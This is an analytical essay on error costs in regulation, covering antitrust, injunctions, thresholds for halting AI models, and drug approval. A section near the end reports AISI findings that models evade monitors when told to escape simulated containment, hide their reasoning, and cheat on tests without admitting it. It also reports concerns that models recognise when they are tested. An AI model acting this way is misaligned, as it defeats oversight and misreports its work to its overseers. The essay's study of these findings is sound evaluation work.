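Other gaps in the data push the estimate down. Enforcement ended most of these cartels, which would otherwise have lasted longer. Investigators often suspect that a cartel began earlier than they can prove. And cartels that are never discovered, possibly including some of the most durable, are missing from the data. Baker cites a later paper by Harrington and Yanhao Wei that generally supports using discovered cartels to estimate how long cartels last. Larger samples are still limited to discovered cartels. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) analyses every price-fixing case the US Justice Department brought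 between 1961 and 2013, but its more than 500 cartels are only those that prosecutors found.

So the data can't show how long a typical cartel lasts, but they do show that many survive for a decade despite being illegal. Easterbrook wanted cartels banned, but their survival is still a problem for the self-correction premise. A cartel ought to be one of the easier monopolies for a market to correct, because each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others, whereas a single dominant firm has no partners who could undercut it.

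### The monopolies that did erode

Defenders of self-correction cite firms that lost their dominance. Padilla and Evans, in *Designing Antitrust Rules for Assessing Unilateral Practices*, build on Easterbrook's approach and name seven that had come close to monopoly: General Motors in cars, IBM in computers, RCA in televisions, Kodak in film, Xerox in photocopiers, U.S. Steel in finished steel and Harley-Davidson in motorcycles. The Cato Institute has published case studies of other firms that commentators once thought unassailable, including the A&P grocery chain, Myspace and Nokia. Cato draws on Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that the most important long-run competition comes from new and better products, which are hard for a regulator to foresee.

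Baker replies that the seven firms on the first list generally kept their dominance for decades. Padilla and Evans themselves say these positions were "not ephemeral". They make a more modest claim than Easterbrook does, that competition puts "some limitation on the magnitude and duration of monopoly profits". If a monopoly's profits shrink every year, the total loss from tolerating it has an upper limit, even if the monopoly takes a long time to disappear.

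That is correct, but the limit may be high. If competition reduces the annual loss by a constant percentage, the sum over all years is:

Total loss = loss in the first year ÷ yearly rate of erosion

Suppose a monopoly costs society $10 million in its first year. If the loss then falls by 20 percent a year, the total is $50 million. If it falls by 5 percent a year, the total is $200 million. A mistaken ban that costs $1 million a year would cost $96 million if it lasted 96 years, as the ban on minimum resale prices did. That is worse than tolerating the monopoly in the first case but better in the second. Which mistake is worse therefore depends on how fast the loss from the monopoly shrinks. A list of firms that eventually declined doesn't show that rate, and it omits monopolies that haven't declined yet.

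The government sued several of these firms, but Crandall and Elzinga (2016) provide some evidence against crediting the suits, rather than markets, with their decline. They examined ten prominent monopolisation cases, including those against IBM, Kodak and General Motors, that ended in a conduct remedy, an order telling a firm how to behave instead of breaking it up. In some cases the order had no effect beyond the costs of litigation and compliance, and in others it probably left consumers worse off.

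This finding lowers the estimated cost of false negatives, which Easterbrook's critics tend to overlook. A false negative is costly only to the extent that intervention would have prevented the harm. If the available remedy does nothing, society bears the cost of the monopoly whichever way the court rules, and the trial is an added expense. However, ten cases are a small sample, and Crandall and Elzinga evaluated orders against particular firms. An order that failed against IBM may still have made other companies more careful.

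### Hovenkamp and the evidence from mergers

Hovenkamp traces the self-correction premise to the economists George Stigler and Milton Friedman. In the 1940s and 1950s they tried to replace theories of imperfect competition with models in which competition nearly always prevails unless government restrains it. By the time Easterbrook defended this view, Hovenkamp argues, economists who studied industries were already abandoning it because theories of imperfect competition were easier to test and more useful for policy. He attributes the error-cost framework's survival today mainly to its promotion by firms that profit from weak enforcement.

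The point about economics is more useful than the point about motives. The framework's premises aren't false just because firms promote it out of self-interest, as they may well do. Easterbrook could have made the same charge of self-interest against rivals who file antitrust suits.

Hovenkamp thinks the damage is greatest in merger policy, which he says took "a significant wrong turn" in the mid-1980s. Mergers are a good place to look for false negatives, because the authorities approve a merger on the expectation that it won't hurt customers. If prices rise afterwards and stay up, the approval was a mistake and entry has not corrected it. Baker cites two surveys of empirical research that found prices tend to be higher in more concentrated markets, contrary to Bork's view that a market with only a few firms will usually behave competitively. These comparisons are suggestive, but concentrated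 markets can also differ from others in their costs, so a price gap does not measure the effect of any particular merger.

Blocking a merger can also go wrong. *False Positives, Real Casualties*, an article on the competition-policy blog Truth on the Market, gives the example of the American airline Spirit. The government stopped JetBlue from buying Spirit to preserve a low-cost competitor, but Spirit then went bankrupt and left the market. This outcome weakens the government's case but does not settle whether the decision was a false positive. The merger would also have removed Spirit as an independent competitor, so the harm from blocking it depends on how much better JetBlue would have used Spirit's planes and routes than the firms that replaced Spirit.

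### How long legal errors last

Easterbrook also claimed that bad precedents outlive bad monopolies. Baker finds this "hard to credit" and compares how long cartels last with how long some precedents stood before the Supreme Court abandoned them. The table below shows his examples alongside Levenstein and Suslow's median cartel duration.

| Error or harm | Direction of the legal error | How long it lasted |
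|---|---|---|
| *Appalachian Coals* (1933), which let rival coal producers sell through a joint agency | Too lenient | 7 years |
| *Schwinn* (1967), which banned many limits on where dealers could sell | Too strict | 10 years |
| Lower courts' approval of payments to delay generic drugs | Too lenient | About 10 years |
| Ban on minimum resale prices (1911) | Too strict, according to the Court in 2007 | 96 years |
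| Median convicted international cartel | Not applicable | 7 years, usually cut short by enforcement |

Apart from the ban on minimum resale prices, the legal errors lasted about as long as the cartels. Two of the four errors were too lenient, which can prolong a monopoly. For about a decade, anyone who challenged a payment to delay a generic drug had to overcome both the patent holder's money and the courts' approval of the deal.

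But Baker's list has the same weakness as the list of fallen monopolies. It consists mostly of errors that somebody corrected. The Supreme Court has never revisited its very strict merger decisions of the 1960s, which almost nobody now defends.

Those merger decisions do little harm today because lower courts stopped following them. Devlin and Jacobs say that firms and judges often find ways around a bad rule long before the Court overrules it. They also argue that a wrongful ban does less harm than Easterbrook assumed. A firm that can't use the best practice will use the next best, so society loses only the difference between the two. That difference may be trivial if a firm can get the same result with a differently worded contract, or large if the ban covers a product that has no close substitute.

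The ban on minimum resale prices is the hardest case for this view because it stood for so long, but it lost much of its force over that time. In 1919 the Court allowed a manufacturer to announce its resale prices in advance and stop supplying any shop that discounted, as long as it didn't negotiate an agreement. Between 1952 and 1975 Congress let states permit resale price agreements in certain industries. In the 1980s the Court made such agreements harder to prove, and in 1997 it dropped the automatic ban on maximum resale prices. A well-advised manufacturer could therefore often control its retail prices legally, but only by following a strict procedure that didn't allow it to give a discounting shop a second chance.

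It is also unclear whether the ban was a mistake. Economists who defend minimum resale prices say these prices protect shops that spend money on service. Without them, customers can get advice from a good shop and then buy from a discounter. If protecting service is the main effect, a minimum price should raise sales as well as prices, because better service attracts customers.

After the Court lifted the federal ban in 2007, some states kept their own, which created a natural experiment. In a 2014 working paper that Baker discusses, Alexander MacKay and David Aron Smith used household shopping data on more than 1,000 categories of branded goods to compare the 15 states most likely to judge resale prices case by case with the nine most likely to keep a flat ban. When prices changed, they were usually higher in the more permissive states, and the quantity sold was usually lower. That pattern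 fits harm to competition better than improved service.

MacKay and Smith did not check systematically which manufacturers were setting minimum prices, and some customers may have valued better service enough to outweigh lost sales to others. Wright has questioned how much their results prove, as have Lambert and Michael Sykuta in a joint article. But if MacKay and Smith are right, the Court erred when it lifted the ban, and Easterbrook's supporters have lost their best example of a long-lasting legal error.

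How long an error lasts depends partly on who made it. In 2008 the US Justice Department adopted a report saying that it should challenge a dominant firm's conduct only if the harm was substantially out of proportion to the benefit. A new head of the antitrust division withdrew the report in 2009. Whether or not the policy was a mistake, it lasted less than a year, which would be very short for a Supreme Court precedent.

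### Google, Meta and the market's next product

Two recent American cases forced judges to decide how much weight to give to self-correction while it was still under way.

In 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine on their devices. In September 2025 he refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement.

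Generative AI was an important reason for Mehta's caution. Chatbots such as ChatGPT had begun to answer questions that people used to type into a search engine, and their makers had the money and technology to challenge Google, which older search companies lacked. He still applied the ban on exclusive deals to Google's own chatbot, Gemini, so that Google could not use the same contracts to shut out its new rivals. The ruling implies that markets can correct themselves but that a dominant firm can obstruct the process, which is close to the lesson of the Microsoft case.

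In error-cost terms, the arrival of chatbots lowered the expected cost of a remedy that was too weak, since competition might make up for the weakness, but it did not reduce the cost of a harmful remedy. That is a sound reason for a lighter order, but it has little bearing on the years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, by which time Google had dominated search for well over a decade.

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the federal appeals court in Washington to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). State governments want a ban on payments for default placement because otherwise, they say, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct",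 as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to throw out the whole verdict. It argues that it won by competing on the merits and that doing so is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

The Justice Department and Google have jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to prioritize the search appeal and hear oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still disputing in Mehta's court what his order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* describes Google's complaint that enforcers are demanding measures that go beyond the order.

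The case against Meta depended even more directly on market change. The FTC sued in 2020 over the company's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, which it said had preserved a monopoly in "personal social networking services", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. In November 2025 another Washington judge, James Boasberg, ruled for Meta. The FTC had to prove that Meta still held a monopoly, and he found that Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube for users' time.

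In October 2026 the FTC was pressing the appeals court to reinstate the suit, as MediaPost reported in *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Meta's answer relies on how people use its apps. It told the court that posts by friends make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's main feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). These figures are good evidence that the product has changed but weaker evidence of why, since Meta decides what the feeds show. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, is among the groups that have urged the court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

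Defenders of self-correction can fairly point to TikTok, which grew out of short videos rather than the market for friends' updates that concerned the FTC. This is the kind of competition that Schumpeter expected and that regulators are bad at predicting. But Boasberg ruled 13 years after Meta bought Instagram, and his finding that Meta has no monopoly now does not show that its users lost nothing in the meantime. If the purchases did suppress competition in those years, the market's correction came too late to compensate those users.

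American enforcers have failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company. The third was a case in Virginia over Google's advertising business, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. When judges find a violation but refuse a break-up, they can impose only conduct remedies, which Crandall and Elzinga found useless or worse in the ten cases they studied.

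## How likely must harm be before intervention is the cheaper error?

Easterbrook and his critics argue about which error does more damage across a whole class of cases. An official deciding a single case needs to know how likely harm must be to justify intervening, and that depends on how much damage each mistake would do.

Take the government that must decide whether to halt an AI model. Let p be the probability that the model is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. A halt is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the model alone is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Halting is cheaper when

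p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so nobody has to estimate either cost in dollars.

| Cost of a false negative, compared with a false positive | Halt if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 67% |
| The same | 50% |
| Twice as much | 33% |
| 10 times | 9% |
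| 50 times | 2% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

Easterbrook thought false positives usually do more harm than false negatives, so his view belongs in the top row. The civil courts' "more likely than not" test belongs in the second row.

### What goes into each cost

Each error cost is the difference in outcomes between two decisions in the same state of the world. C_FP is how much worse off society is when the government halts a harmless model than if it had left the model alone, including any chilling effect on other developers. C_FN is how much worse off society is when the government leaves a harmful model in use than if it had halted the model. Neither cost includes damage that would have happened under both decisions.

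Suppose a harmful model left in use does 1,000 times as much damage as a wrongful halt. If a halt would prevent all that damage, the threshold is 0.1 percent. If copies of the model have already spread and a halt would prevent only a tenth of the damage, C_FN is 100 and the threshold rises to 1 percent. If a halt would prevent nothing, no probability of harm can justify it. Crandall and Elzinga's ten antitrust orders suggest that this last case is plausible.

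A halt can also do damage. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, gives the example of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries, and some may have added to global warming. The phase-out has these drawbacks whether or not CFCs damage the ozone layer, so they raise the threshold for intervention by making a wrongful ban worse and a justified ban less valuable.

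Each intervention therefore has its own error costs and its own threshold. Suppose the government could restrict the model to vetted users instead of halting it. Suppose also that a wrongful restriction costs a tenth as much as a wrongful halt, and that a justified one prevents 80 percent of the damage. The restriction is then better than doing nothing if the probability of harm is above about 0.01 percent. A full halt is better than doing nothing above 0.1 percent, but better than the restriction only above about 0.45 percent. For this reason, Kaivanto proposes that the regulator also compare the net benefits of every measure that passes the test. People who argue only about whether to halt tend to skip this comparison and so overstate the case for halting.

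### The same inequality in court

American judges face this problem when a plaintiff asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the defendant until the trial. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, told trial judges to choose the course that would minimise the costs of being mistaken. He was by then a federal appeals judge, and he wrote the rule as a formula. Grant the injunction only if

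P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. The judge should grant the injunction if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd. Solving for P gives P > Hd ÷ (Hd + Hp), which is the decision threshold with different letters. A plaintiff with a 40 percent chance of winning should get the injunction if Hp is more than one and a half times Hd.

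Only irreparable harm counts, because money awarded after the trial can compensate for the rest. Hospital Products, one of the world's two main makers of surgical staplers, had cut off its American distributor, which was holding unsold staplers worth between $10 million and nearly $30 million. The distributor could ordinarily have recovered its losses later, but Hospital Products was insolvent, so it might never have collected. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond to compensate Hospital Products if the injunction proved wrong. The appeals court upheld the injunction.

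Posner wrote that the formula summarized the factors judges already considered and was "not offered as a new legal standard". He acknowledged that judges usually could not put numbers on those factors. Nobody had tried to quantify the distributor's loss in this case.

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win the case, which can differ greatly from the probability of harm. Suppose residents sue to stop the release of an AI model because the developer skipped a legally required safety test. They may be almost certain to win even though the chance of a disaster is only 1 percent. A judge using Posner's formula would include 1 percent of the disaster's harm in Hp, and would grant the injunction if the disaster was large enough.

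The Supreme Court made that much harder in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California because it could injure whales and other marine mammals. The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong legal case needed to show only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that such harm is likely. Read strictly, this sets a fixed minimum probability however large the harm would be, and the residents would lose. The Court also compared the harms on each side and found that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any injury to the animals. Appeals courts have since disagreed about how far a judge may still trade probability against size.

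If courts didn't require a minimum probability of harm, a plaintiff could get almost any injunction by describing a big enough disaster. But the requirement makes the preliminary injunction a poor tool against unlikely but very large harms. A government that wanted to act on a 1 percent risk would probably need a statute authorizing it.

### Adding a test

Officials rarely know p directly, so they estimate it from a base rate, which is usually a guess, and the results of some tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent of new frontier models are harmful, that wrongly halting a harmless one costs 1 unit, and that wrongly leaving a harmful one in use costs 1,000. The threshold for halting a model is then 1 ÷ 1,001, or just under 0.1 percent. The base rate is about ten times higher, so a government with no tests would minimise expected cost by halting every model.

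A test can change that. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of harm after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the result is to come from a harmful model as from a harmless one. This leads to the condition that Wright and Mungan use for antitrust evidence, and the government should halt the model when

Likelihood ratio > (P(harmless) ÷ P(harmful)) × (C_FP ÷ C_FN)

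In the example, the right-hand side is 99 × 1/1,000, or 0.099. A model therefore stays in use only if a harmless model would be at least ten times as likely as a harmful one to produce its test result. A weak test will seldom give such a result.

Kaivanto works out the consequences with signal detection theory, the statistics of telling signal from noise. Each model gets a test score. Harmless models' scores form a bell curve, and harmful models' scores form another with the same spread but a higher average. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If d′ is 0, the test is no better than a coin toss. In the example, a weak test has a d′ of 1, which means a randomly chosen harmful model will outscore a randomly chosen harmless one about 76 percent of the time. A strong test has a d′ of 3, which raises that to about 98 percent.

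If the average harmless model scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the best cut-off score is

Cut-off = (ln(required likelihood ratio) + d′² ÷ 2) ÷ d′

The natural logarithm of 0.099 is about −2.31. With the weak test, the cut-off is −2.31 + 0.5 = −1.81, far below the average harmless model's score, so nearly every model fails. With the strong test, the cut-off is (−2.31 + 4.5) ÷ 3 = 0.73, so most harmless models pass.

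The table applies these rules to 10,000 models, of which 100 are harmful. It also includes a version where a false negative costs only 50, so the required likelihood ratio is 1.98.

| Cost of a false negative | Test | Harmless models halted | Harmful models caught | Total error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None (halt everything) | 9,900 (100%) | 100% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | Weak | 9,554 (96.5%) | 99.8% | 9,800 |
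| 1,000 | Strong | 2,306 (23.3%) | 98.8% | 3,464 |
| 50 | None (halt nothing) | 0 | 0% | 5,000 |
| 50 | Weak | 1,172 (11.8%) | 42.7% | 4,035 |
| 50 | Strong | 416 (4.2%) | 89.8% | 924 |

When a false negative costs 1,000, the weak test reduces the total error cost by only about 1 percent compared with halting everything. The strong test reduces it by about two thirds, almost entirely by sparing harmless models. It misses slightly more harmful models than the weak test does, because a regulator who can recognise most harmless models can justify letting some doubtful cases through. The makers and users of safe models therefore have the most to gain from better testing.

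Even with the strong test, only about one in 24 halted models is harmful. A regulator who followed this rule would look incompetent in hindsight, and critics could list many safe models that the regulator had stopped. The rule would still have the lowest expected loss of those available, provided that a false negative really is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive.

If a false negative costs 50 times as much as a false positive, rather than 1,000 times, the best rule with a weak test is very different. The regulator halts about one harmless model in eight and misses more than half of the harmful ones. Two people who agree about the base rate and the test can therefore want opposite policies because they disagree about the size of the harm. The base rate matters just as much. If only 0.1 percent of models were harmful and a false negative still cost 1,000 times as much as a false positive,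 the best rule with a weak test would halt about 31 percent of harmless models and catch about 69 percent of harmful ones.

### Red, amber and green

Kaivanto built the model to settle a dispute between supporters of the precautionary principle and supporters of the innovation principle. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective protection against serious harm. Under the innovation principle, regulators should take full account of what a rule would do to innovation. Kaivanto argues that the moderate versions are compatible, because each requires a regulator to count the costs of both errors, and that they correspond to opposite ends of the same calculation.

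In the red zone, the best cut-off is so low that practically any test result would lead to a halt, so there is no point in waiting for the result. In the green zone, the cut-off is so high that practically no result would lead to a halt, so the regulator can let the product go ahead. In the amber zone between them, the result could change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

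The regulator chooses how near to certainty "practically" has to be. With Kaivanto's illustrative tolerance of 0.004, the weak-test example falls in the amber zone, because about 3.5 percent of harmless models would still pass. The example would turn red if a false negative were more than about 2,300 times as bad as a false positive, and green if a false negative were less than about four times as bad. With the strong test, the red zone begins only when a false negative is about 25 million times as bad. Better tests thus greatly widen the range of cases in which evidence is worth collecting.

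In the amber zone, the best rule can halt 96 percent of harmless models, so "amber" is an odd name for it. Waiting and monitoring usually means leaving the product in use, which at these error costs is the better choice for very few test results. The zones help a regulator judge whether a test is worth running, but the regulator still needs the cut-off to decide about a particular model. Waiting is easier to justify if the model runs only on a small scale in the meantime, as in the regulatory "sandboxes" that Kaivanto favours, because that limits the damage from a false negative.

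If d′ is zero, the amber zone disappears, and even a tiny difference between the expected costs of the two errors makes one extreme the best policy. Kaivanto uses this to explain polarisation. People who don't trust the scientists in effect set d′ to zero, so those who fear the harm more want a ban and those who value the product more want no restrictions. Both groups can be reasoning correctly from their own estimates.

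The extreme versions of both principles don't fit the model. Kaivanto quotes one statement of the precautionary principle that would block an activity until scientists have shown that damage "will not occur". That sets the threshold at zero, which makes sense only if a false negative causes infinite loss or a false positive causes none. At the other extreme, someone who would accept no loss of innovation, however great the danger, treats a false positive as an infinite loss.

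Kaivanto doubts that regulators can apply the model to general-purpose AI. Its uses and abuses are open-ended, so nobody can list all the costs of either error, and interest groups will dispute any numbers put forward. This is a serious objection to calculating an exact cut-off, but regulators can still work backwards from the probability of harm to the cost ratio that would justify a halt. If the evidence leaves a 1 percent probability of harm, a halt is worthwhile only if a false negative costs more than 99 times as much as a false positive. People who think the ratio is 1,000 and people who think it is 5,000 don't need to settle their disagreement, since both would halt. Their disagreement with someone who puts it at 50 is more worth discussing, because that person would not halt.

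### How well do today's tests separate safe models from dangerous ones?

Nobody yet knows whether current AI safety tests are closer to the weak case or the strong one. To measure d′ directly, researchers would need test results from models they already knew to be harmful. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, so developers have to argue from indirect evidence.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases its conclusion on experience with earlier models, direct assessments of the current ones and experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes. It also names several ways it could be wrong. For example, its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, or might recognise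 more often than it believes that they are being tested.

If models do recognise tests, discriminability suffers badly, because a dangerous model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will get the same score as a safe one. The phrase "very unlikely" is also hard to compare with a threshold, since it could mean a probability of 2 percent or 0.01 percent. In the worked example, only 2 percent would warrant a halt.

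Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and they did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

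The doubt about detection affects the calculation most. If Anthropic's methods would produce a reassuring result for a dangerous model almost as often as for a safe one, the likelihood ratio of that result is close to 1, and the probability of harm stays near the base rate, which in the example is ten times the threshold. Limited capability gives stronger reassurance, but that reassurance will disappear as models improve, and telling safe models from dangerous ones will then depend more on alignment tests and monitoring.

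The evaluators also disagree with developers about whether particular models have crossed warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models that existed in mid-July was low. But even with extensive access to Anthropic's private data, it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Developers set such thresholds well short of the danger point.

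Monitoring is the main alternative to testing a model in advance. A second AI model watches what an AI agent does, and often reads the agent's written reasoning, so that the developer can stop the agent before it does damage. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, has tracked how well monitoring works. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to do so. In one set of tests, AISI told models to break out of weak simulated containment while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models got past the monitor more often than earlier ones had. AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace written reasoning.

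In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. Instructing a model to evade a monitor tests whether it can, not whether it would choose to, so the results don't show that today's monitors are missing dangerous behaviour in ordinary use. They do suggest that d′ could fall as models become more capable. In the worked example, if d′ fell from 3 to 1, the best rule would halt 96 percent of harmless models instead of 23 percent.

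Flawed tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Every model that AISI has checked for cheating on tests attempted it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of solving it. A model that passes a hacking test this way may seem to have a skill it lacks, and a regulator who trusts the score could halt it unnecessarily. The models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning and did not reliably admit to it when asked. Cheating is itself worrying, so the same result can overstate a model's abilities and reveal a real problem with its conduct.

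### Setting a threshold when the estimates are poor

Developers mostly decide by capability thresholds, promising extra safeguards once a model has a named ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare these with risk thresholds, which directly limit the probability and severity of harm. They note that companies setting capability thresholds seem to ask mostly whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely that is. This can make the thresholds too strict, since many things can prevent the harm, including a lack of people willing and able to cause it.

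Koessler and colleagues want whoever sets a risk threshold to decide openly how to balance false negatives against false positives. People will set a higher threshold if they worry more about lost benefits and the cost of safeguards, and a lower one, to leave a margin of safety, if they worry more about harm. Koessler and colleagues think this margin should be larger for severe or irreversible harms.

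Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators in other industries had copied their risk limits from a different industry or country, and that few had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The highest acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

The Dutch nuclear industry has an unusually explicit limit on large accidents. An accident that kills ten people must have a probability below one in 100,000 per year, one that kills 100 below one in 10 million, and one that kills 1,000 below one in a billion. Each time the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold, whereas the expected-cost formula would lower it only about tenfold if each death counts equally. The Dutch rule therefore treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as much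 worse than 100 accidents that kill ten each. That may be reasonable, for example because a very large accident disrupts the rest of society, but then the disruption should be counted in C_FN, where people can argue about its size.

Uncertainty about the probability of harm doesn't by itself lower the threshold for intervention in an expected-cost calculation. A regulator who thinks the probability is equally likely to be zero or 0.2 percent should act as if it were 0.1 percent. Lowering the threshold to add a margin of safety makes sense if the regulator is averse to large losses, or if the estimates tend to be too low. There is good reason to suspect that AI risk estimates are. A developer whose release depends on a low estimate has an incentive to produce one, as Koessler and colleagues point out, and with so little data from past incidents, the estimate would be hard to disprove. If developers'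 figures are ten times too low, a reported risk of 0.02 percent is really 0.2 percent, which changes the decision in the worked example from approval to a halt.

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. For now, they would use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which evaluators can check more reliably. They would also prefer that regulators, not companies, decide how much risk is acceptable, because much of the harm would fall on outsiders. Under the threshold formula, if a developer bore all the losses from a wrongful halt but only a tenth of the losses from a disaster, its own threshold in the example would be about 1 percent, ten times higher than society's.

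## What have drug, aviation and food regulators learned from both kinds of error?

Estimates of AI risk are hard to check because there are few past cases, but regulators of medicines, aircraft and food have decades of them. In these fields, intervening wrongly or wrongly failing to intervene can kill people or ruin businesses, and researchers can often count the losses afterwards.

### The patients nobody sees

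Drug regulators who want to avoid blame have a reason to delay approval, even if delay kills more people, because the victims of a harmful drug are easier to identify. When an approved drug injures people, their doctors may connect the injury with the drug, and the victims may hire lawyers. Newspapers report the scandal and legislators ask officials why they approved the drug. When a good drug arrives two years late, the people who die in the meantime are recorded as dying from their disease. Their families may never hear of the drug, and nobody can tell which patients it would have saved.

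*Counterpoint*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM against precautionary regulation of AI, attributes up to 15,000 deaths to the FDA's slow approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug. This is an advocate's upper estimate, and it depends on how many patients would have taken the drug and how many of those it would have saved, neither of which anyone could observe.

Visible victims shaped American drug law. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, almost all of them in Europe, and in 1962 Congress voted unanimously for stricter rules. Manufacturers already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the new law also required them to show that it worked. But thalidomide's problem was safety, and the old law had already kept most of the harm out of the United States because the FDA had not approved the drug for sale.

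Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the new law's effects. Companies introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year as drugs between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. To value the missing drugs, Peltzman estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay, and supplemented it with experts' evaluations of particular drugs. He concluded that patients lost far more from the effective drugs they didn't get than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net effect like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, gives the net cost as $300 million to $400 million a year and adds that the law had not made ineffective drugs less common.

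The most basic objection is to measuring a drug's value by what consumers spend on it. Congress passed the law because it thought patients and doctors often could not tell whether a drug worked. If they can't, their spending is a poor guide to its benefit. Reason expected the FDA's defenders to make this objection. Peltzman's expert evaluations answer it only in part.

The fall in new drugs may also have had other causes, such as researchers having already made the easier discoveries. Comparing the years before and after 1962 can't separate their effects from the law's. Eight years is also too short to show how often a disaster like thalidomide would occur without the extra testing, so the benefit of preventing one remains largely a guess.

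Peltzman's study is still valuable simply because it counted the losses from delay. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes several attempts to measure whether the FDA approved or rejected drugs too readily, and says policymakers gave these attempts an "exceedingly chilly reception".

### Different diseases, different error rates

The FDA usually limits the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5 percent, regardless of how deadly the disease is. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what limit would minimise the expected cost of both errors. They used US data on the burden of disease to set the relative cost of approving a useless drug (a false negative in the terms used here) and rejecting a useful one (a false positive).

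In the working-paper version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) put the best limit at 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, and at 1.2 percent for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. By this standard, the FDA is much too strict about pancreatic cancer drugs and slightly too lenient about prostate cancer drugs.

To see what such a change would do, suppose a trial is just large enough to recognise a working drug 80 percent of the time at the usual limit. If the trial stays the same size and only the limit changes, the standard statistics give these results:

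| Chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of rejecting a working drug |
|---|---|
| 1.2% | 29% |
| 2.5% | 20% |
| 27.9% | 1.3% |

For a patient with months to live, a one in five chance that officials will reject a working drug may well be worse than a one in four chance that they will approve a useless one. But if more than a quarter of useless drugs for pancreatic cancer won approval, companies would have a reason to submit weaker candidates. A larger share of the drugs submitted would then be useless, so the best limit on false approvals would become stricter again.

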